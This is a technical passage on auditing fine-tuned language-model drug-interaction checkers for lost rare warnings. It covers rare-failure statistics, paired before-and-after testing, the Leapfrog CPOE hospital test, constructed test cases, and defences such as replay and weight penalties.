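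The cases must also be independent. Three hundred versions of one patient, with only the age changed, reveal little more than a single case. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists two further conditions for drawing conclusions from a safety test. The test cases must resemble those in real use, and passing them must reflect a general ability rather than familiarity with the test.

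Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result favors one failure rate over another. Suppose a system passes 520 tests without a failure. This result is about 14 times as likely at a true failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it hardly helps distinguish between those rates. A few hundred cases without a failure can therefore support a claim that a checker misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous orders, but not fewer than 1 in 1,000.

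The upper bound is not a best estimate of the miss rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can be counterproductive when people use them in later decisions, and recommends starting from what is already known. If every miss rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after 300 cases without a miss would be 1/302, or 0.33%. A hospital that used the 1% bound to predict harm would expect about three times as many misses. Evidence that a general model misses many well-known interactions would justify a more pessimistic starting point.

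### Selecting dangerous cases on purpose

A hospital doesn't have to wait for dangerous orders to turn up in a random sample. It can search a large set of records for pairs in an interaction database, test all of those orders and add a random sample of the rest. To estimate what would happen on the ward, it then gives each order a weight of

1 / (the chance of selecting that order).

Suppose a group of hospitals has a million orders, and 500 of them contain a listed severe interaction. The evaluators test the model on all 500, each with a weight of 1, and on 2,000 of the remaining 999,500, each with a weight of 499.75. The model flags 475 of the dangerous orders, for a recall of 95%, and 20 of the harmless ones. In the test set, 475 of the 495 alerts are correct, or 96%, but the 20 false alarms represent 9,995 among the million orders. The realistic positive predictive value is therefore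 475/10,470, or 4.5%.

Reweighting is correct on average over many samples, but the large weights mean that a few orders can make the estimate from one sample far off. Suppose that one of the 2,000 supposedly harmless orders contains a severe interaction that the database lacks, and that the model misses it. That order stands for about 500 others, so it would cut the estimated recall from 95% to about 48%. If the sample happened not to include it, the estimate would stay at 95%.

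Pooling dangerous orders by mechanism reduces the number of cases a hospital needs. Several drugs slow the elimination of methotrexate, for example, and a hospital could collect 300 cases across all of them instead of 300 for each. However, the resulting bound applies only to the group as a whole, which brings back hidden stratification on a smaller scale. If the pool contains 30 pairs with 10 cases each, a pair that the model always misses produces 10 misses, which are easy to notice. If the pool follows ordinary prescribing, the same pair might contribute one case, and its single miss would look like a random error. Evaluators should therefore include roughly equal numbers of each pair and weight the results by prescribing frequency only to estimate performance on the ward.

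### Comparing the same cases before and after

A hospital can measure the effect of fine-tuning by testing the original and adapted models on the same dangerous cases. Suppose it has 300 cases covering many drug pairs with severe interactions, and the original model catches 285 of them and the adapted model 255.

| | Adapted model catches it | Adapted model misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model catches it | 249 | 36 | 285 |
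| Original model misses it | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 255 | 45 | 300 |

The models agree on 258 cases, so those cases don't help show which one is better. In the other 42, the fine-tuned model missed 36 interactions that the original model detected, and detected 6 that the original missed. If fine-tuning had made the model neither better nor worse, each change would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the chance of 36 or more losses would be about 1 in 700,000. Recall fell by 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 14.

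The calculation is a one-sided version of McNemar's 1947 test. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend it for checking whether a language model has deteriorated after a change such as compression. They point out that the usual way of comparing two accuracies treats them as if they came from separate samples. This ignores that many of the same questions are easy or hard for both models, and for typical language models it overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. With more than 20,000 questions, their paired test detected a fall in accuracy of only 0.3 percentage points.

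A loss as large as the one in the table would also be clear in two separate samples of 300. Pairing matters more for smaller losses. If the adapted model caught 276 cases instead of 255, with 10 lost and 1 gained, recall would fall from 95% to 92%. If losses and gains were equally likely, at least 10 of the 11 changes would be losses only 0.6% of the time. With two separate samples of 300, a drop in recall at least this large would appear about 7% of the time even if the models' true recall were the same.

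Losses may also be concentrated in one mechanism. Kübler and colleagues found that pooling all the results works best when a model gets worse at every kind of task, whereas looking for the largest drop works best when only one kind is affected. Suppose the 300 cases cover ten mechanisms. In one of them the adapted model loses 8 cases and gains none, and in the other nine combined it loses 8 and gains 8. The pooled result, 16 losses and 8 gains, would arise by chance about 8% of the time. For the single mechanism, the chance is 1 in 256, or about 4% after multiplying by ten to account for the ten mechanisms examined. Evaluators should define the mechanisms before they see the results, since otherwise they could choose a grouping to fit any few losses.

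Kübler and colleagues also suggest shortening a test by removing questions whose answers are unlikely to change. They asked one model each question ten times, with some randomness, and discarded the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed nearly half of a large question set but kept 86% of the changes that heavy compression later caused. For drug interactions this seems risky, because it would discard pairs that the general model always flags. The hospital relies on those warnings, and the 14% of changes that the shortened test missed show that such answers can change too.

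### Changes between identical runs

An unchanged model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Kübler and colleagues ran a model twice with identical settings and no deliberate randomness, and 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. With different hardware or software, 2.4% to 2.8% did. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can slightly change the result, which sometimes changes the answer. That order varies with the equipment and with the other requests it is processing.

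At such rates, about 4 to 8 of 300 cases would change between two runs of the same model. One lost pair is therefore weak evidence of forgetting, but 36 losses against 6 gains is strong evidence. A hospital can measure this background rate by running the original model twice on its own cases and comparing the results.

Deliberate randomness adds more variation, and the earlier test of three models suggested that it can affect a fifth of the answers or more. Evaluators can run each case several times and record the share of runs with an alert. Running 300 cases ten times each measures how stable the answers are, but it doesn't add new patients or drug pairs. If a model has a 90% chance of flagging a case on each run, there is a 65% chance that it misses the case at least once in ten runs. A checker on the ward usually gets one attempt per order, so the average over runs estimates its recall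 better than a rule that requires an alert in every run. The individual misses show which cases the model flags inconsistently.

### The price in false alarms

Lowering the alert threshold to recover a lost pair adds false alarms. For a pair that occurs in 1 of 50,000 admissions, false alarms can vastly outnumber correct alerts. In a million admissions, a model with 95% recall and 99% specificity would catch 19 of the 20 dangerous cases, but it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms (1% × 999,980). Only about 1 in 527 alerts would be correct.

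Raising the recall to 100% would barely change this figure, because false alarms far outnumber true positives. *The First Positive*, on medical tests for rare conditions, gives a more extreme example. For a condition that affects 1 in 250,000 people, a test that detects every case but has a false-positive rate of 1 in 13,000 has a positive predictive value of 4.9%. If the test instead misses a tenth of cases, the value falls to 4.5%.

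A checker for the invented pair would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.017% for one in ten of its alerts to be correct. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would require testing the checker on about 17,500 harmless orders without a false alarm. Harmless orders are easy to find, unlike dangerous ones.

The figure of 1 in 527 would be too low for a checker that looks for many interactions at once. If 1,000 severe pairs are each as rare as this one and never occur together, 1 in 50 admissions contains one of them. At the same recall and specificity, about 66% of alerts would then be correct. The 1 in 527 figure applies when the extra false alarms are accepted in order to detect a single pair.

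### Extrapolating from more common failures

Since 2025, researchers have developed ways to estimate failure rates that are too low to count directly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a question can have a small chance of producing a bad answer even if the answer in the test was fine. They measure this chance, p, for each test question and convert it to a score,

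score = −ln(−ln p).

For the riskiest questions, they find that the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. As an invented example, suppose the highest chance of a miss is 1% among 100 dangerous orders and 4% among 1,000. The line then predicts about 11% among 10,000 and 21% among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough for a warning, but not for setting an alert threshold. The method assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the later ones, and the ten highest scores can vary a lot between test sets. If fine-tuning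 has made the model worse at handling one drug pair that the test doesn't contain, the trend among the other pairs may not reveal it.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the change made by fine-tuning itself. They studied models that had learned to write safer computer code, so that failures had become rare. At each word, they compute

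ln p(α) = ln p(original) + α × [ln p(original) − ln p(tuned)] + a constant.

An α of −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and an α of 0 gives the original. Values above 0 extrapolate past the original, away from the fine-tuned model, which makes failures common enough to count. In one example, an α of 4.5 produced 124 failures in 1,024 attempts, or 12%. The researchers then use the word probabilities in those failures to estimate how steeply the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, and extend a straight line with that slope back to the two real models to estimate their failure rates.

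A slope of 1.4, for instance, would put the fine-tuned model's failure rate at 0.12 × e^(−5.5 × 1.4), or about 1 in 18,000. Because the slope is in the exponent, making it just 10% steeper would roughly halve the estimate. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates the researchers had counted directly. One of the worst was five times too high, and another was about an eighth of the true rate. All the tests used one 8-billion-parameter model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

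The same failures can also be reweighted to estimate the rate without assuming that the line is straight. But this method can only count kinds of failure that the exaggerated model produces. In one task, none of the fine-tuned model's failing programs appeared among those from the exaggerated model. The reweighted estimate was about 1% of the true rate, while the extrapolated estimate was 31% too high.

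Other methods save effort by steering the sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that reweighting 1,000 steered samples gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary ones. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but devote more of the sampling to unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared several estimators on small models and found that some estimate too high and others too low, and that some can estimate zero for an event that does occur.

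Most of this is unnecessary for a checker that answers "Yes" or "No", because a developer can calculate the probability of a miss on a given order directly from the two logits. The sampling methods would be more useful for a model that writes treatment plans, because a warning can take many forms and a developer needs the full answer to see whether it includes one. For either kind of model, these methods can estimate how often it misses the interaction between methotrexate and trimethoprim only if a test case includes both drugs.

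## Testing a model on constructed dangerous cases

A hospital can test an interaction checker on a drug pair that never appears in its records by inventing a patient who takes both drugs. American hospitals have tested their rule-based ordering systems this way since 2008, and the results show how many of a product's warnings can be missing once it is in use on a ward. The same method can show whether fine-tuning has made a model miss interactions that it used to flag.

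### The Leapfrog test

The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that publishes hospital safety ratings, has a test that checks whether a hospital's ordering system warns prescribers about dangerous orders. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital and the University of Utah designed the test and based almost all of its orders on real cases in which a patient was harmed or died.

The Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) describe how a hospital tests its computerised physician order entry (CPOE) system. The hospital downloads a list of 9 to 13 fictitious patients, each with an age, weight, diagnosis, allergies and laboratory results, and enters them into its live ordering system or an exact copy of it. It then downloads a set of orders for these patients. A clinician who regularly prescribes at the hospital enters and signs each order, records any warning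 that appears, and cancels the order before entering the next. The hospital submits the answers online and receives its score immediately. Most hospitals finish in under three hours.

The orders fall into eight categories. Seven contain dangerous orders, such as an inappropriate combination of drugs, an excessive dose, or a drug that is unsafe for the patient's age or diagnosis. The eighth contains minor interactions that should not trigger a warning, because doctors who see too many warnings learn to ignore them. In the practice version, the system should warn about combining the antidepressant citalopram with the anti-nausea drug metoclopramide, but not about combining two common laxatives.

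The score is

orders with a correct warning / dangerous orders that the hospital can place.

An order that the system refuses to accept, for example because the dose is too high, also counts as correct. If the hospital doesn't stock a drug, the order is left out of both numbers, so the test, like the hospital's own records, doesn't cover unfamiliar drugs. To meet the standard in the Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital must score at least 60% and enter at least 85% of its inpatient medication orders by computer.

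Several rules make cheating harder. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that every hospital gets a slightly different test, drawn at random from a larger set of questions. Some orders are harmless controls. A hospital that reports warnings for too many of them, or exceeds either of two three-hour time limits, gets no score and must wait 120 days to try again. Afterwards, Leapfrog reveals only the missed orders that could have killed a patient and the unnecessary warnings about minor interactions, since hospitals could otherwise learn the answers. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports that fewer than 1% of hospitals a year were disqualified.

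Other rules keep the test close to what happens on a ward. A pharmacist may not enter the orders, and warnings that only a pharmacist would see do not count. If junior and senior doctors get different levels of warning, the hospital must test the lowest level. Hospitals in the same group must each take the test, even if they use the same software.

### Scores since 2008

In an early round, 214 hospitals took the test between June 2008 and January 2010. InformationWeek's *CPOE Systems Fail Leapfrog Test* reported that their systems missed half of the routine errors and a third of the potentially fatal ones. Classen and colleagues then followed the scores over ten years. They counted interactions, allergies, duplicate drugs, wrong routes and excessive single doses as basic checks. Advanced checks mostly require more information about the patient, such as age, diagnosis or kidney function.

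| | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals tested | 157 | 1,812 |
| Mean score | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |

Co and colleagues report that more recent scores average about 75%. Almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024. The rise since 2009 is hard to interpret because the group of hospitals changed so much. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (Holmgren and Bates, 2021) avoided this problem by following the same 1,183 hospitals. Their mean score rose from 59.3% in 2017 to 66.5% in 2018.

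Holmgren and Bates also compared hospitals that scored just below and just above 50%, the score needed for a better published rating. Hospitals that narrowly missed the better rating improved by 8.4 percentage points more in the following year than those that narrowly earned it (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 16.8). Their systems did not give noticeably more unnecessary warnings, so they had probably not just switched on every warning. Such tests may therefore help hospitals improve as well as measure their performance.

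Higher scores also seem to go with less harm, though the size of the effect is doubtful. Co and colleagues cite a 2013 study that found 43% fewer preventable drug injuries for every five-point increase in score. At that rate, a ten-point increase would prevent about two thirds of these injuries (1 − 0.57² ≈ 68%). Warnings alone could hardly prevent that many, so hospitals with high scores probably differ in other ways too.

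### One database, many hospitals

Hospitals usually buy their interaction database from one company and their record software from another. Co and colleagues tested how much the hospital's own setup matters. They switched on every alert in Medi-Span, a database from Wolters Kluwer, and ran it through one hospital's 2018 version of the Leapfrog test before anyone had installed it in a record system. They then compared the results with those of hospitals using the same database.

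| Type of dangerous order | Every alert on | Mean across hospitals, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 100% | 78.0% |
| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| Excessive single dose | 100% | 80.6% |
| Excessive daily dose | 100% | 80.4% |
| Known allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Unsuitable for the diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
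| All orders | 94% | 65.7% |
| Potentially fatal orders | 100% | 81.2% |

Individual hospitals scored between 24.2% and 100% overall. In every category, including potentially fatal orders, their scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

Which company made the record software accounted for only about 0.1% of the differences between hospitals. Scores also varied within hospital groups, even when the whole group used one record system and one database supplier. In 2024, they ranged from 69% to 93% in one such group of 17 hospitals and from 26% to 89% in another of 16.

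The overall average also masked a decline in interaction warnings. Across the 358 hospitals that used Medi-Span at some point from 2017 to 2019, the mean overall score rose from 61.1% in 2017 to 65.7% in 2018 and 68.8% in 2019. The score for drug interactions rose slightly, from 77.6% to 78.0%, and then fell to 72.3%.

Two of the five researchers work for Wolters Kluwer, which benefits if low scores come from hospitals' choices rather than its product. But the hospitals' results came from an independent test, and scores varied between hospitals with the same software, which supports that explanation. The 94% figure measures only recall. A hospital that switched on every alert would get many false alarms, and the study does not report how many.

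### Why a missing alert isn't forgetting

These results are evidence about how hospitals configure rules, not about fine-tuning, because Medi-Span was not trained on patient records. Hospitals can set a minimum severity for alerts, hide interactions with weak evidence, or reclassify an interaction from severe to moderate. The interaction stays in the database, and an administrator can find the setting and reverse it. A fine-tuned model has no list of settings that shows which interactions it no longer flags.

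Some warnings are missing because the record lacks the information they require. For example, many hospitals do not keep pregnancy status up to date, so the software cannot warn that a drug may harm a fetus.

Hospitals also switch off some alerts on purpose, to spare doctors warnings they would ignore or because they expect a pharmacist to catch the error. Classen and colleagues object that pharmacists had also reviewed orders in the real cases behind the test, and patients were still harmed. Removing a dangerous option from the order menu can sometimes work better than an alert. Some hospitals have done this for vincristine, a cancer drug that is deadly if injected into the fluid around the spinal cord, by removing that route from the menu. This may partly explain why hospitals scored so much higher than the database on wrong routes.

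Good results for a general model do not show that a version fine-tuned on one hospital's data is safe. Co and colleagues recommend testing AI ordering tools at least once a year with a method like Leapfrog's. They expect performance to vary even more between hospitals than it does for rule-based tools, but give no figures.

An audit for forgetting needs many more interactions than the Leapfrog test includes, chosen by how often they appear in the fine-tuning data. The Leapfrog test concentrates on frequent serious errors and covers many kinds of danger with few orders. Its early version had 50 orders for adult hospitals, and only some of them tested interactions.

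### Choosing the interactions

The evaluators start by listing every drug pair that an interaction database grades D or X, including pairs with drugs the hospital does not stock. Pharmacists then mark any pair for which the hospital has decided against an alert. They should do this before anyone sees the results, so that nobody is tempted to excuse a miss as intentional.

Next, the evaluators count how often each remaining pair occurs in the fine-tuning data and sort the pairs into three groups, with zero, 1 to 10, and more than 10 occurrences. They should count in the final training file, after all filtering, and search for every name of each drug. They also need to link separate prescriptions for the same patient and allow for drugs such as brivudine, whose effect lasts for weeks after the last dose.

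If a dangerous pair occurs 12 times in the fine-tuning data and is labeled "no alert" every time, fine-tuning trains the model directly on the wrong answer. Evaluators should report such pairs separately from those with correct labels.

Choosing pairs at random could leave one group too small to study. In the invented hospital, about 550 of the 1,000 severe pairs never occur, and almost none of the others occur more than 10 times. Real pairs vary much more in frequency, so a hospital can probably find enough common ones if it looks for them. The evaluators might pick 100 pairs from each group. Both groups should have a similar mix of grades and mechanisms, because otherwise a difference between them could mean that one contained harder interactions.

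### Writing the cases

The evaluators invent several patients for each pair. Three patients per pair would give the audit 900 dangerous cases. The cases should vary in how they name the drugs (generic, brand or abbreviation), the length of the medication list (perhaps 3, 8 or 15 drugs) and the style of the record, from a tidy list to a hurried nurse's note. The evaluators can also replace drug names with placeholders in a few extra versions, as Liang and colleagues did, to find out which words the model relies on.

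Each dangerous case also needs a matching safe case, with the same patient and note but a harmless alternative to one of the two drugs. A model that flagged every patient on methotrexate would catch all the dangerous methotrexate cases, but it would also flag the safe cases that still include methotrexate.

A language model can draft the cases, but a pharmacist has to check them because the replacement drug might interact with another drug on the list. The "safe" drugs that Zhao and colleagues chose automatically have this weakness. At two minutes per case, checking 900 dangerous cases and their 900 twins would take 60 hours.

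### Comparing the two models

The evaluators run the original and the adapted model on all 1,800 cases, with the same instructions, settings and alert threshold. They report recall separately for each frequency group and each grade, along with the false alarms on the safe twins. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Times in the fine-tuning data | Grade X recall, original | Grade X recall, adapted | Grade D recall, original | Grade D recall, adapted | False alarms, original | False alarms, adapted |
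|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 94% | 70% | 89% | 64% | 14% | 5% |
| 1 to 10 | 95% | 83% | 90% | 79% | 13% | 5% |
| More than 10 | 96% | 97% | 91% | 94% | 14% | 4% |

After fine-tuning, the model did better on common drug pairs but much worse on pairs absent from the hospital's data. The hospital's ordinary test records would not show this decline.

The change in each row matters more than the level, because a drug pair that is rare on the wards may be rare or common in the general model's training texts.

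The pattern across rows is also a clue to the cause. If fine-tuning had lowered the score for "Yes" equally on every prescription, recall would have fallen for the common pairs too. An equal fall in all three groups would suggest either that this had happened or that the adapted model had become worse at following the instructions.

The evaluators should base their margins of error on the number of pairs, not cases, and list each pair that the adapted model misses in all three versions.

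Pharmacists then review both models' failures without knowing which model produced each one. Some failures will come from faults in the case, such as a wrong answer key or a dose too low to matter. If the pharmacists reviewed only the adapted model's failures, they would remove faulty cases that counted against it and keep those that counted against the original. They should also check a sample of correct alerts, because a model can flag a dangerous case for the wrong reason.

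The developers must not use the cases for training, as examples in the model's instructions, or to choose the alert threshold. If they add the missed pairs to the training data, a better score on those pairs may show only that the model has memorised them. A hospital could give its developers the results for a third of the pairs so they can find and fix problems, and keep the rest sealed for the next audit.

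### A worked case: methotrexate and trimethoprim

Suppose the fine-tuning data include many patients on methotrexate and many on trimethoprim, but none on both. A pharmacist writes a test case about a 72-year-old woman with weak kidneys who takes 15 mg of methotrexate every Monday, prescribed by an outside clinic for rheumatoid arthritis. She develops a urinary infection, and a hospital doctor orders trimethoprim. The safe version of the case is identical except that the doctor orders cefalexin, a cephalosporin antibiotic.

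The pharmacist writes three versions of the case. The first lists three drugs by their generic names. The second lists 12 drugs, with co-trimoxazole under its brand name, "Bactrim". The Leapfrog instructions also use this brand name, although they list almost all other drugs by their generic names. The third is a nurse's note that mentions methotrexate only as "MTX Mon". The table shows invented probabilities of a severe interaction.

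| Version | Dangerous case, original | Dangerous case, adapted | Safe twin, original | Safe twin, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list, generic names | 88% | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| Long list, "Bactrim" | 82% | 18% | 12% | 2% |
| Nurse's note, "MTX Mon" | 18% | 27% | 12% | 2% |

With an alert threshold of 50%, the original model catches two of the three dangerous cases and the adapted model catches none. But the adapted model still gives every dangerous case a much higher probability than that case's twin, so it seems to have retained the information about these interactions. It has also learned to distinguish the two versions of the nurse's note, which the original model hardly did, presumably because it did not recognise "MTX".

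A threshold of 10% would let the adapted model catch all three dangerous cases without flagging the twins. The developers would still have to test that threshold on many other harmless prescriptions, because three twins are too few to reliably estimate how many false alarms it would cause on a ward.

If the adapted model had given both the dangerous cases and their twins 2%, the evaluators would need the relearning test described earlier.

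### What repeated updates can do

A hospital that fine-tunes its model every year needs to repeat the audit every year. In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much biomedical language models forget over a series of updates. They trained a model on ten tasks in sequence and, after each one, tested it on all the tasks it had learned so far. The tasks included answering questions about research, checking scientific claims, and sorting articles by topic. One used a dataset on drug interactions.

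The researchers repeated this with eight different orders of the tasks and eleven training methods. They measured forgetting by backward transfer, which is

the average of (accuracy after the last task − accuracy just after learning the task),

taken over all tasks except the last. A value of −40 means that accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 40 percentage points. The table shows the average accuracy on all ten tasks at the end, for a model with 222 million weights.

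| Training method | Final accuracy across the eight orders |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one task at a time | 19% to 36% |
| A version of LoRA designed for repeated updates | 35% to 48% |
| Fine-tuning with five stored examples of each earlier task | 58% to 64% |
| A separate small add-on for each task | 72% to 73% |
| Training on all tasks together | 75% to 77% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, backward transfer was between −32 and −58, meaning that the model had learned the tasks but lost much of that learning in later training. Reordering the same ten updates also changed the results substantially, and accuracy often fell sharply at particular updates instead of declining steadily. Passing an audit after one update is therefore weak evidence that the model will pass after the next.

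Zeng and colleagues also tested one task order on models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights. The 0.6-billion model ended at 41% with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 23% for the original model under the same conditions. Larger models helped some methods but not others, so a hospital that changes its general model cannot assume its old training method will still work.

Models forgot relatively little on tasks like the one on drug interactions, in which they identify the relationship between two things mentioned in a text. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a task tests whether a model understands a text about an interaction, not whether it remembers one the text doesn't mention. Zeng and colleagues also measured only accuracy, which is a poor measure of performance on rare cases. But their ten tasks differed from one another much more than one year's prescriptions differ from the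 next year's, so a hospital's model will probably forget less.

Small losses can still add up. If each yearly update lowers recall by 2 percentage points, the model misses 6 more cases in a test of 300, about as many as can change between two runs of the same model. But after five updates, recall has fallen by 10 points. Evaluators should therefore compare every new version with the original general model as well as with the previous version.

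The hospital should also repeat the audit when it changes the instructions to the model, the alert threshold or the supplier of its general model. When it adds a drug to its list, it should add new cases, even if the model has not changed.

### Checks on the ward

Before doctors see any alerts, the hospital can run the adapted model on real orders as they arrive and show the results only to evaluators. The evaluators can check the same orders with the original model and the interaction database, then ask pharmacists to review the disagreements. The most useful disagreements are over orders that the original model flags and the adapted model does not.

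Silent running gives a realistic estimate of false alarms, but it finds few rare interactions. If the invented hospital's 30,000 admissions cover one year, three months would include about 150 dangerous orders, but there would be about an 86% chance of seeing no case of any particular drug pair.

After launch, the hospital can count the orders that the model let through but a pharmacist changed. Each one is a possible miss that the evaluators can turn into a new test case. But if pharmacists begin to trust the model and check less carefully, the count can fall even when the model is missing more interactions. An occasional independent review of a random sample of orders can reveal this.

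Staff report so few adverse drug reactions that a lack of reports is no evidence that the model is safe. But a single confirmed report is enough reason to run the same case on both models immediately and to test related interactions.

The hospital should also enter fictitious patients into the live system, as in the Leapfrog test. The model may be able to recognise an interaction but never receive the name of one of the drugs, because the software cuts off long medication lists or leaves out prescriptions from other clinics. Testing the model by itself would not reveal this fault.

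### Rules for updated models in the US and EU

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them, and a significant change can require another review. A manufacturer can avoid some repeat reviews by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The FDA first issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices on December 4, 2024, and the current version dates from August 18, 2025.

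The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises manufacturers to describe their planned changes, how they will develop and test them, and the changes' possible effects. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the guidance also explains which changes still need a new application.

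Fine-tuning a separate version for each hospital would be a local change under the guidance. According to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidance's first version, the plan should specify whether changes apply to all devices or differ between patients or sites, and whether they are made automatically or by a person. A manufacturer could include the audit in its plan, for example by promising to reject any local version whose recall on absent pairs falls by more than 2 percentage points.

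The guidance only makes recommendations. Knobbe Martens, another law firm, quotes the FDA's statement that such documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities. Some checkers may not need FDA review, because US law exempts certain software that advises clinicians if they can independently review the basis for its advice. A manufacturer's plan covers only the changes it describes, so it would not automatically cover fine-tuning that a hospital did on its own initiative.

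The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many AI medical devices. Article 43 requires these systems to be reassessed for compliance after any substantial modification. If a system continues to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the first assessment. Under Article 25, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the legal duties of a provider, which include testing the system and monitoring it in use. However, the Act sets no minimum recall for rare interactions.

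These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, 2026). A checker already in use by the later date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and further fine-tuning might count as such a change.

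## Ways to keep rare interactions covered

When an audit shows that a model has lost some of its warnings, the hospital can change how it trains the model, add checks outside the model, or both. Most of the evidence on training methods concerns general skills, such as following instructions, not drug interactions. A database lookup covers rare drug pairs more directly, but databases have gaps too, and the model may have some of the same gaps.

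### Replaying what the model already knows

Replay mixes older material into the fine-tuning data, so that training penalises the model for forgetting it. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replay the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. *MSSR* (2026) attributes this partly to replay changing only the data and working well with LoRA. Some other defences require developers to estimate how much each of billions of weights matters.

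The obvious material to replay is the model's original pretraining data, but Prashant and colleagues point out that most developers keep at least part of it secret, so researchers often use public text instead. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) compares three ways of training a general model with 14 billion weights on text that other language models wrote from 178 official Brazilian treatment guidelines: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and full fine-tuning with an equal amount of general web text mixed in. The smaller training set had 4,450 examples and the larger one had 17,800. The other tests in the table cover medical knowledge in Portuguese, university entrance exams and following instructions.

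| Training method | Guideline questions, smaller set | Other tests, smaller set | Guideline questions, larger set | Other tests, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 68.8% | 27.9% | 68.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 66.3% | 66.9% | 86.3% | 64.1% |
| LoRA | 65.2% | 62.8% | 77.1% | 61.1% |
| Full fine-tuning with replay | 65.6% | 67.4% | 80.0% | 64.3% |

With the smaller set, replay recovered about a quarter of the loss on the other tests. With the larger set, it recovered almost nothing and lowered the score on the guideline questions by 6 points. The replayed web pages were mostly in English, so Portuguese text might have worked better.

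Other experiments found larger benefits. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) reports that replay can even help a model learn the new task. In small models, it helped as much as having up to 1.87 times the data on that task. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replay prevents most of the forgetting caused by a high learning rate, so developers can use a high rate to finish training sooner.

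Random web pages hardly ever mention methotrexate with trimethoprim, so replaying general text gives the model few examples of that pair. A hospital could replay examples of rare interactions instead. It might write three dangerous cases and three similar but safe ones for each of 1,000 severe pairs, then add these 6,000 examples to 100,000 local prescriptions. If 500 of the local prescriptions were already labeled "alert", the total would rise to 3,500, and the overall odds of "alert" would become almost seven times as high. The developers would then have to divide the model's predicted odds of "alert" by the same factor to avoid too many false alarms.

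The closest evidence for replaying drug pairs during fine-tuning comes from MedCL-Bench, where replaying five stored examples of each earlier task prevented much of the forgetting. Those examples helped preserve whole tasks, which may be easier to retain than single facts. A model might also memorise the replayed pairs and still forget related ones. The hospital could check for this by replaying two thirds of its pairs and testing the model on the rest.

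Replaying interaction pairs from a database during fine-tuning can be useful even though software can look them up. A model that still recognises a listed pair can also catch it in a nurse's note or take the dose into account.

### Limiting how far the weights move

Developers can also penalise the model for moving away from its original weights. The simplest version is

total loss = loss on the new data + λ × the sum of (w − w₀)² over all weights,

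where w is a weight's current value, w₀ is its original value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When Prashant and colleagues taught two models facts about invented authors, this penalty reduced the average loss on general tests from 9.6 to 5.4 points in one model and from 9.0 to 6.4 in the other. Both learned the new facts about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning.

A method that ignored the most surprising words in the training data did much worse. One model's general scores held steady, but its accuracy on the new facts rose only from 53.5% to 53.8%. A hospital's local abbreviations are surprising words too, so this method could keep the model from learning what the hospital wants to teach it.

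Since a small change in the weights can still flip an answer, some researchers penalise changes in the answers instead. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = the sum of p_old × ln(p_old / p_new) over all possible answers.

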